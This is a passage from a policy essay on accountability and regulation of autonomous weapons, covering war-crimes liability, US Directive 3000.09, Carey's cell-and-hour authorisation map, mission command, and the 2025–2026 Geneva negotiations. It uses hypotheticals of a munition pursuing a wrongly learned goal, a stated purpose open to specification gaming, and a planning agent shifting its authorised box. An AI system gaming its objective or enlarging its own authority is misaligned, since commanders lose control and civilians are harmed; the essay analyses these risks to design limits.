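Investigators have to ask separately whether a strike fell outside the authorisation and whether anyone broke the law. A strike that destroys an enemy tank 100 m beyond the edge of the authorised box breaches the commander's order but probably not the law of war. If the order allows attacks on everything in a town, a strike can comply with it and still be unlawful.

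Under the draft text in Geneva, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", Sari notes. Russia also places responsibility on the commander who assigns the mission and orders its execution, according to the Lieber Institute. The difficulty is showing that a particular person did something wrong.

Whether a commander is guilty of a war crime usually depends on what they knew and intended. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court covers intentional attacks on civilians and on medical transports that display the protective emblem. Its general rule requires intent and knowledge, and the court's judges have set a high threshold for knowledge that a result will follow. A commander who merely accepted a substantial risk to ambulances might therefore escape conviction there. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of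 attacking civilians.

Sari recounts that the appeal judges in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the object was contributing to military action. Nobody held any belief about the vehicle that the example munition hit. A court would presumably have to ask instead whether the commander could reasonably have believed that the system would distinguish troop carriers from ambulances in that box. The answer would depend on the test results the commander had seen and on any earlier incidents.

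The state's responsibility doesn't depend on a guilty mind in the same way. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces, and a state generally answers for its officials even when they exceed their authority. A state therefore can't defend itself by saying that the munition went outside its authorisation. It is responsible only if it breached a legal duty, however. If the staff did everything feasible to verify the target, the state has met that duty, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaches the separate ban on attacking civilians, so the family of a patient killed by mistake could be left without a legal claim.

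Developers are further from the strike but may have made some of the decisions behind it, such as how closely an object must match a target profile. A programmer who makes an honest mistake is unlikely to be guilty of helping to commit a war crime, because that requires a culpable state of mind. In US civil cases, a 1988 Supreme Court decision protects military contractors from many claims over design faults if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. This rule encourages companies to report faults they know about but gives them less reason to look for others.

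The state that buys the weapon also has to check that it can be used lawfully. The ICRC says a change affecting how a weapon works requires a new legal review. An army that retrained a munition's recogniser for a new theatre might therefore have to review the munition again before using it there.

### The accountability gap

JURIST notes that Human Rights Watch has warned of accountability gaps in AI weapons. The argument is that a strike can be seriously wrong without anyone being to blame, because the commander didn't intend it, the developer didn't order it, and punishing the munition would be meaningless. The strength of this argument depends on why the strike happened.

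| Why the munition exceeded its authorisation | Who is most likely at fault | What would be hard to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong information | Staff who kept the no-strike list, or developers who tested the recogniser | That a further check was feasible |
| A badly written task | The planner and the officer who approved the order | That they should have noticed the ambiguity |
| A wrongly learned goal | Developers and testers | That anyone could have found out before launch |
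| An order that changed after launch | Commanders who gave the munition a long authority without a reliable recall | That a shorter authority was practical |

The gap is widest when the weapon has learned the wrong goal. Suppose the munition that left its empty box at 17:50 had passed every reasonable test, its developers had seen no sign of the fault, and the commander had good reason to trust the results.

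One reply is that launching an unpredictable weapon is itself the wrong, which follows from the ICRC's comparison with blind firing. This is a good answer if the commander knew or should have known that the weapon was unpredictable, but it doesn't help much if thorough tests had made the weapon look predictable.

Another reply is that the gap already exists with human crews. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the American military disciplined 16 people but brought no war-crimes charges, reasoning that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The same problem would arise with autonomous weapons and could be worse, because investigators would have no gunner to question about the choice of target.

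The gap should also shrink with experience. The first strike caused by a hidden fault may not be anyone's crime, but a commander who knows about the fault and sends the same software into a similar box has a much weaker excuse. This works only if armies record such strikes and tell the people who launch the next munition about them. Some lawyers would also make states pay for unlawful harm by autonomous weapons without proof of fault. That would compensate the patient's family even if no court could decide whom to punish.

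## Procedures and rules for setting the limits

Armies can learn from a wrong strike only if someone is required to record it, find out why it happened and change what the next crew does. Whether a limit is right depends on other procedures, followed before launch. An onboard monitor can enforce a 500 m circle around a hospital, but people have to choose that distance, find out where the hospital is and notice when it moves.

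| Procedure | What people decide | When the decision goes out of date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal review | Whether an army can use the weapon lawfully | When its software, targets or role change |
| Testing | How often it fails, and in what conditions | In new terrain or weather, or when the enemy adapts |
| Approval | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | When a mission goes beyond what officials considered |
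| Updating maps and lists | Where the protected sites are now | Sometimes within hours |
| Logging | What the munition must record and transmit | When new software makes decisions that nobody records |
| Investigation | Why a strike went wrong | When the army changes the software or the orders |

An army could follow every slow procedure, such as legal review, properly and still launch with the wrong map.

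### What the American directive requires

The United States has published unusually detailed rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the previous version never used the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 text doesn't use it either.

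An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it has to end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The word "complete" seems to settle one ambiguity in the example order, because a munition that starts its dive ten seconds before 18:00 and hits after 18:00 has not completed the engagement in time. If the radio link is dead, the munition can't get further input, so it has to break off.

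The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. A strike on a farm lorry clearly qualifies. The strike at 17:20, after a ceasefire that the munition received no notice of, is harder to classify. The commander intended to hit such vehicles at launch but no longer did at impact, and the definition doesn't specify which moment counts.

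The directive requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it makes one senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before any unit receives it. At the first review, they check that the weapon is designed to stay within limits of time and area. At the second, they check, among other things, that testers have assessed the weapon against realistic enemy countermeasures, that developers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, and that somebody is watching for changes in the environment that could make it fail. A weapon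 needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. If officials had considered a munition's use only in deserts, sending it to a snowy front would probably require a new review.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a particular formation of tanks, but as autonomous if the operator only specifies a model of tank. The example munition, which may attack any vehicle of one class, would therefore need approval, while a drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its pilot picked would not. The directive also exempts supervised systems that defend a manned base against missiles, so a battery like the Patriots of 2003 would probably not need the review today.

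In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Defense Department to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not bind the CIA. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the department would not discuss the reviews. Outsiders can therefore judge the written procedure but not how strictly officials apply it.

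The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which may include the planning software that draws the box. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The imaginary planning agent that moved the edge of the box by a few hundred metres is a good argument for this. If the directive covers only the munition, its reviewers could approve one that obeys its limits without examining the software that sets them.

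### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the secretary of war, as the administration calls the defence secretary, 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. The department doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version.

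Critics worry about what a quick revision would remove. The memorandum is also meant to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and Senator Gallego (2026) asked whether anyone had properly analysed how the changes might endanger American troops, for example through friendly fire. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January departmental memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. But that requirement is still in the only public text of the directive, so it is unclear which document a developer would follow. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for a modest update that tightens the definitions.

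According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft on 10 June that would write the review process into law and require ways to intervene or end an attack, as well as records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The committee's version of the annual defence bill largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to make the most of them. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association called the draft's passage through the full Congress uncertain.

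The committee would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could supply some of the data missing from combat footage, such as how often a munition dives towards an ambulance and breaks off. Under the same draft, the Pentagon's operational testing office would check that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

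### Britain in and out of the loop

The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three different policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners. Britain's, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can be involved by setting the weapon's limits in advance, so this formula is looser than it may sound.

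Ministers have found it difficult to explain when a human must control a weapon. The armed forces minister recently argued that there "must be a human in the loop" and also that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". The two statements can be reconciled if the first describes the normal case and the second an exception, but that leaves open the important question of who may declare the exception and for how long.

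Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises Britain's plans partly because the ministry fails to record civilian harm. That criticism applies whatever level of human involvement Britain chooses. Without such records, an army can't compare the mistaken strikes its operators approved with those its software made alone, and it has little basis for deciding when to stop requiring human approval.

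### Carey's map of cells and hours

A commander can decide where and when a weapon may act alone, even if nobody approves each strike. Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, proposed a system for this in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He argues that approving each strike requires a radio link, time to decide and an operator who isn't overloaded, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. A Ukrainian commander describes a belt about 25 km deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Within it, jamming routinely cuts the link, and attacks come faster than operators can review them.

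Carey would have the commander exercise judgement earlier, in two decisions. The first is the choice of a program, which sets the classes of target a weapon may attack, its rules of engagement and its level of autonomy. Warships with the Aegis air-defence system already work roughly like this. The captain picks a set of rules for the expected threat, and the system acts within them. But the right program for a drone may change from one village to the next, and the commander can't switch programs by radio if the link is down.

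In the second decision, staff therefore map the changes by dividing the area into cells and giving each one a risk class, a ceiling on autonomy and a period of validity. Each weapon has a certified rating for each program. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a weapon with a suitable rating may select its own targets until the period ends. In a cell with a hospital, the ceiling is lower, and only a weapon with a higher rating may select its own targets. Any other weapon needs direct human control.

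The munition changes mode when it crosses a line or at a set time, so it needs no message to do so. When a period expires, it drops to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new designation. A weapon should not be certified to act alone in a cell once its position has become more uncertain than the cell tolerates. Similarly, a munition that has lost satellite navigation needs a growing margin around the hospital.

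Armies already control fire by area and time. With kill boxes, for instance, commanders open and close squares of a grid to attack. Carey's version would also record an author, a time stamp and an expiry for every boundary. After a bad strike, even one that no one had watched, investigators could examine whether the named author had classified the cell correctly and whether the weapon's rating had been obtained honestly.

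The map alone doesn't solve the ceasefire problem. Each cell, like any expiring authority, has to be valid for a short enough period that it lapses before the ceasefire begins.

### How many cells a staff can judge

Carey says these decisions can be set at a level of detail that people can deliberately review. This looks difficult because of the staff time it could require. The enemy's side of a 100 km stretch of front, to a depth of 25 km, contains 2,500 cells of 1 km by 1 km. If staff spend one minute every hour judging each cell afresh, the work takes 1,000 hours a day, or 125 officers on eight-hour shifts.

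With cells of 5 km by 5 km, five officers could set the limits. But a 500 m circle around a hospital covers only about 3% of such a cell, so the staff would either restrict the other 97% as well or accept too high a ceiling next to the hospital. Carey raises the same objection to giving a drone a single program for a whole flight, because a program cautious enough for a village loses most of the benefit over empty ground.

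Staff could save time by renewing unchanged cells in bulk, and Carey would welcome AI that drafts the map for people to approve. This may well work for forests and open fields, but it is open to his own objection to hurried approvals, which he describes as "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". An officer who signs 2,500 machine-drafted cells in ten minutes spends about a quarter of a second on each. It would be better for the software to flag the few cells where something has changed and require the officer to examine those, although the officer could then miss any change the software failed to flag.

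### Stale maps

A cell's expiry time also does not indicate how old the information behind it is. Suppose civilians enter 2% of empty cells each hour and stay. The table gives the share of cells marked empty that contain civilians by the end of the period.

| Age of the information when staff draw the map | Period of validity | Cells marked empty that contain civilians by the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
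| Fresh | 1 hour | 2.0% |
| Fresh | 2 hours | 4.0% |
| 3 hours | 1 hour | 7.8% |
| 3 hours | 2 hours | 9.6% |

When information is three hours old, halving the period helps only slightly, and getting fresh information helps much more. The time stamp on a boundary should therefore be the time of the last observation of the ground, and the expiry should run from then. Otherwise an officer could extend a cell every hour using the same photograph from that morning, and each designation would look new.

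### Areas wrongly declared empty

Some map cells are wrong from the start. Staff may have no reports of civilians in a village because everyone has left or because nobody has looked, and the map can show "no civilians" in both cases. Planners could guard against this by putting unknown cells in a separate class and treating them as occupied. This would rule out some attacks, mostly in the places planners know least about.

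An error of this kind does the most harm when commanders rely on the map to justify using a weak recogniser. They may be tempted to send their worst recognisers to cells marked empty, because a cell that really is empty contains nothing civilian to mistake for a target. Suppose one in 20 of the cells marked empty contains 50 civilian vehicles, and the recogniser wrongly flags 2% of such vehicles. A munition that examines all 50 has a 64% chance of flagging at least one. The average over all cells marked empty is about 3% per cell. A recogniser that wrongly flags only 0.2% would reduce that average to about 0.5%, so commanders still need a good recogniser in these cells.

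### Ratings that suppliers want to raise

Under Carey's scheme, a higher rating lets a weapon operate in more areas. Manufacturers would want one to help sell their weapons, and units would want one so they could use them more widely. A developer can get a higher rating without falsifying results by testing in clear daylight on a road with few lookalikes and truthfully reporting that the recogniser did well. Carey concedes that ratings do not guarantee safety and that certification will never be perfect.

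Asking whether a rating was honestly earned helps investigators only after somebody has been hit. A rating would be more useful beforehand if independent testers issued it and listed the conditions it covers, such as summer, daylight and the vehicle types on local roads. A weapon outside those conditions would drop to its lowest rating. The directive's rule on repeat reviews is consistent with this approach, since it covers changes in the operating environment and the enemy's countermeasures as well as in the software. Independent testers also need money, so the proposed cut to the American testing office looks badly timed.

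### A person's decision in each attack

The main argument for keeping a person's decision in each attack is that an operator with a working video link may see things a map can't show, such as an ambulance beside the target or a crew climbing out with raised hands. The operator also decides seconds before the strike, with much newer information than staff had at launch. And because the operator doesn't depend on the recogniser, they may catch a mistake that every munition with the same software would make.

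Carey replies that a safeguard which works only in ideal conditions is "worse than none at all", because it lets people pretend to exercise judgement. He is right about operators who approve machine-selected targets within seconds. But the argument doesn't support giving up human approval where it works, and he accepts that it works in some places, since fibre-optic drones have a link that nobody can jam. The sensible rule seems to be that a weapon requests approval whenever it has a link and an operator with enough time, and otherwise does no more than the map allows. Commanders would also have to limit the number of munitions per operator, or operators would have too little time to judge each request even with a working link.

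Many campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", which is broader than approving each strike. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, Stop Killer Robots said the core of such control is that users must understand how a system functions and sufficiently limit its operation and effects. A careful version of Carey's map could meet the second condition, but the coalition would still want weapons that target people banned outright. Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the UN secretary-general has called autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed". If that is right, an accurate map and a well-tested recogniser would not make such a weapon acceptable.

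### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object in *Meaningful Human Command* that "control" is too demanding a standard for people, because the term assumes that machines can do little by themselves and that people must micromanage them. They prefer to start from mission command, a philosophy that many Western armies say they follow. The commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and the constraints, and monitors progress, but leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out.

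This describes the job of a commander with 30 munitions in the air better than a model in which one person steers each weapon. It also accommodates the constraints, since a commander's intent normally includes them. A program and a map like Carey's would be one way to write those constraints down for a machine.

Mission command is difficult to apply to software because it relies on trusting subordinates to use their initiative, including in situations their orders didn't foresee. A lieutenant who knows the purpose of an attack can work out that a rumour of a ceasefire is worth checking, or that the general didn't mean to target a vehicle full of wounded soldiers. In software, a stated purpose is one more objective open to specification gaming. Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate machines as only partly able to meet several principles of mission command.

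Letting a munition restrict its own actions is much safer than letting it expand its authorisation. It could be free to hold fire, turn back or ask for help whenever the situation looks unlike the one in its orders. It should not be free to enlarge its authorised area, extend the deadline or add a class of target on the grounds that this would serve the commander's purpose. Under these rules, a mistake about the commander's intent results in a missed attack.

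### The clauses of the December 2025 draft

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would similarly keep a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters. The table applies the most relevant clauses to the example munition.

| Clause | What it would mean for the munition | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No use if people can't anticipate and limit the effects | Staff must know before launch what it might hit in the box | How certain they have to be |
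| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | One class of vehicle, inside the box, until 18:00, one strike | The figures, since nine hours is also a limit |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | It may not extend the box or learn new targets in flight | Goals it learned wrongly before launch |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | A recall, or a device that ends the mission | Whether a device that acts only when the fuel runs out is enough |
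| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | It operates inside the box | Whether the vehicle it hits must be inside too |

Only the first of these is a prohibition. The rest are measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control, so a government could skip one and argue that it had achieved the same result another way.

The "or" weakens the deactivation clause, because a munition that no one can recall would comply if it destroyed itself at the end of its flight, well after a ceasefire had begun. Taken literally, "military objects" in the perimeter clause excludes soldiers, which would amount to the ban on targeting people that the Red Cross wants. It seems unlikely that every government present read it that way.

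The draft also says that states should review a weapon's legality, and review it again after a change that significantly affects how it selects targets. They should test it, including in realistic simulations, and train its operators. They "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. The draft sets no standard for what a munition has to log, although incidents would be hard to investigate without a log.

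### What survived in September 2026

The expert group met for the last time under its old mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations transcript of one session shows that governments were still far apart. The United States said it could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but opposed turning them into a new prohibition when existing ones already covered the matter. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph on investigations, which it saw as interference in states' internal affairs. It also wanted to drop the repeat review after modifications as superfluous.

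The longest argument was about four words that the December draft left out and a later version restored: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Russia said it didn't understand what they would mean in practice. Pakistan answered that each served a different purpose. A commander can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behaviour is predictable, and that judgement is useful only if the weapon reliably behaves as predicted. After a strike, nobody can investigate or hold a person accountable unless the system's decisions are traceable and explainable. Pakistan's answer shows why the procedures before and after launch depend on each other.

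The group dropped all four words from the final report. Human Rights Watch says the group also removed references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The report still contained a description of autonomous weapons, the statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

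The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave a more favourable account, according to the United Nations transcript of a later meeting. He said the report specifies how people exercise control and judgement, and includes measures on accountability and on reducing risk throughout a weapon's life. People must also be able to understand a weapon's use and its expected effects.

Neither account shows what happened to every clause in the table. The chair says the measures for exercising control survived in some form, but he didn't list them. Those measures include the limits on target, duration, area and number, as well as deactivation, the perimeter and the rule against changing mission parameters. Most of the losses that Human Rights Watch names are in the procedures. If developers don't have to consider traceability when they design a munition, an army can hardly add it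 after the first bad strike.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The report then went to the convention's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 full parties to the convention, a majority of its members. But the conference decides by consensus, and Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported on the first day that both countries looked set to oppose such negotiations.

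Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the week. Early on, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

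At about two on Saturday morning, the proposed wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft it. According to JURIST, states will decide only afterwards whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

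Løvold, who wants binding rules, concludes that states will have to pursue them elsewhere, because any one government can veto a protocol in 2028, as it could in 2026. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is a precedent. Its supporters negotiated it outside the convention, and the United States and Russia never joined. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warned before the conference against treating a treaty as the only measure of success. Guidance or a political declaration can also influence how armies behave and prepare the way for law. The new mandate could produce either, if the states that lost the argument over one verb still think the work is worthwhile.

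### A ban, binding limits or national rules

Governments that want to prohibit weapons with uncontrollable effects can argue that commanders can't really authorise a weapon if they can't predict what it will do. Limiting such a weapon to a smaller area or a shorter flight reduces the damage without making the weapon predictable. The United States maintains that existing law already forbids its use. If so, an explicit ban should place few new restrictions on armies that obey the law.

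The United States replies that an unclear ban could have serious drawbacks. No recogniser is fully predictable in new conditions, so the ban could rule out nearly every learned system or none, depending on how strictly states read it. States could narrow the dispute by asking for evidence, for example by prohibiting use in conditions where no independent team has tested the weapon. An inspector could use documents to check whether such testing had been done.

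Binding limits would cover the weapons that pass. Their main advantage is that they apply to both sides. An army that restricts its munitions to short flights and small areas forgoes some attacks, and its commanders will resent this if the enemy accepts no such limits. A treaty could also make practices compatible, for instance by setting a common maximum flight time after a ceasefire or a standard recall signal. A duty merely to "limit duration" would achieve none of this, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would need figures, as the 1996 landmine protocol has.

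Compliance would still be difficult to verify, because no army will let its enemy inspect its targeting software, so investigators can't see the recogniser's threshold or the penalty in its training score. They can, however, establish where and when a munition came down, and compare this with a box and an expiry time that the owner had to register in advance with a neutral body.

States that rely on existing law and national procedure have a stronger case than their critics sometimes allow. Directive 3000.09 is far more specific than anything the Geneva group has produced, and it binds a military that builds these weapons. A department can rewrite a directive in months as the technology changes, whereas a treaty may keep its wording for decades. If Russia is right that automation makes weapons more selective, restrictions might also prevent that improvement. And a government that ignores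 the law it has already accepted is unlikely to obey a new protocol.

The main weakness of this approach is also that the rules are easy to rewrite. One presidential memorandum was enough to put the directive's safeguards up for revision within 90 days, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an individual weapon. People in the area under attack have no say in either decision and may never hear of it. National rules also protect them only from armies that have written such rules. Ukrainians near the front depend on Russia's procedures, and Russia insists that each state should choose its own.
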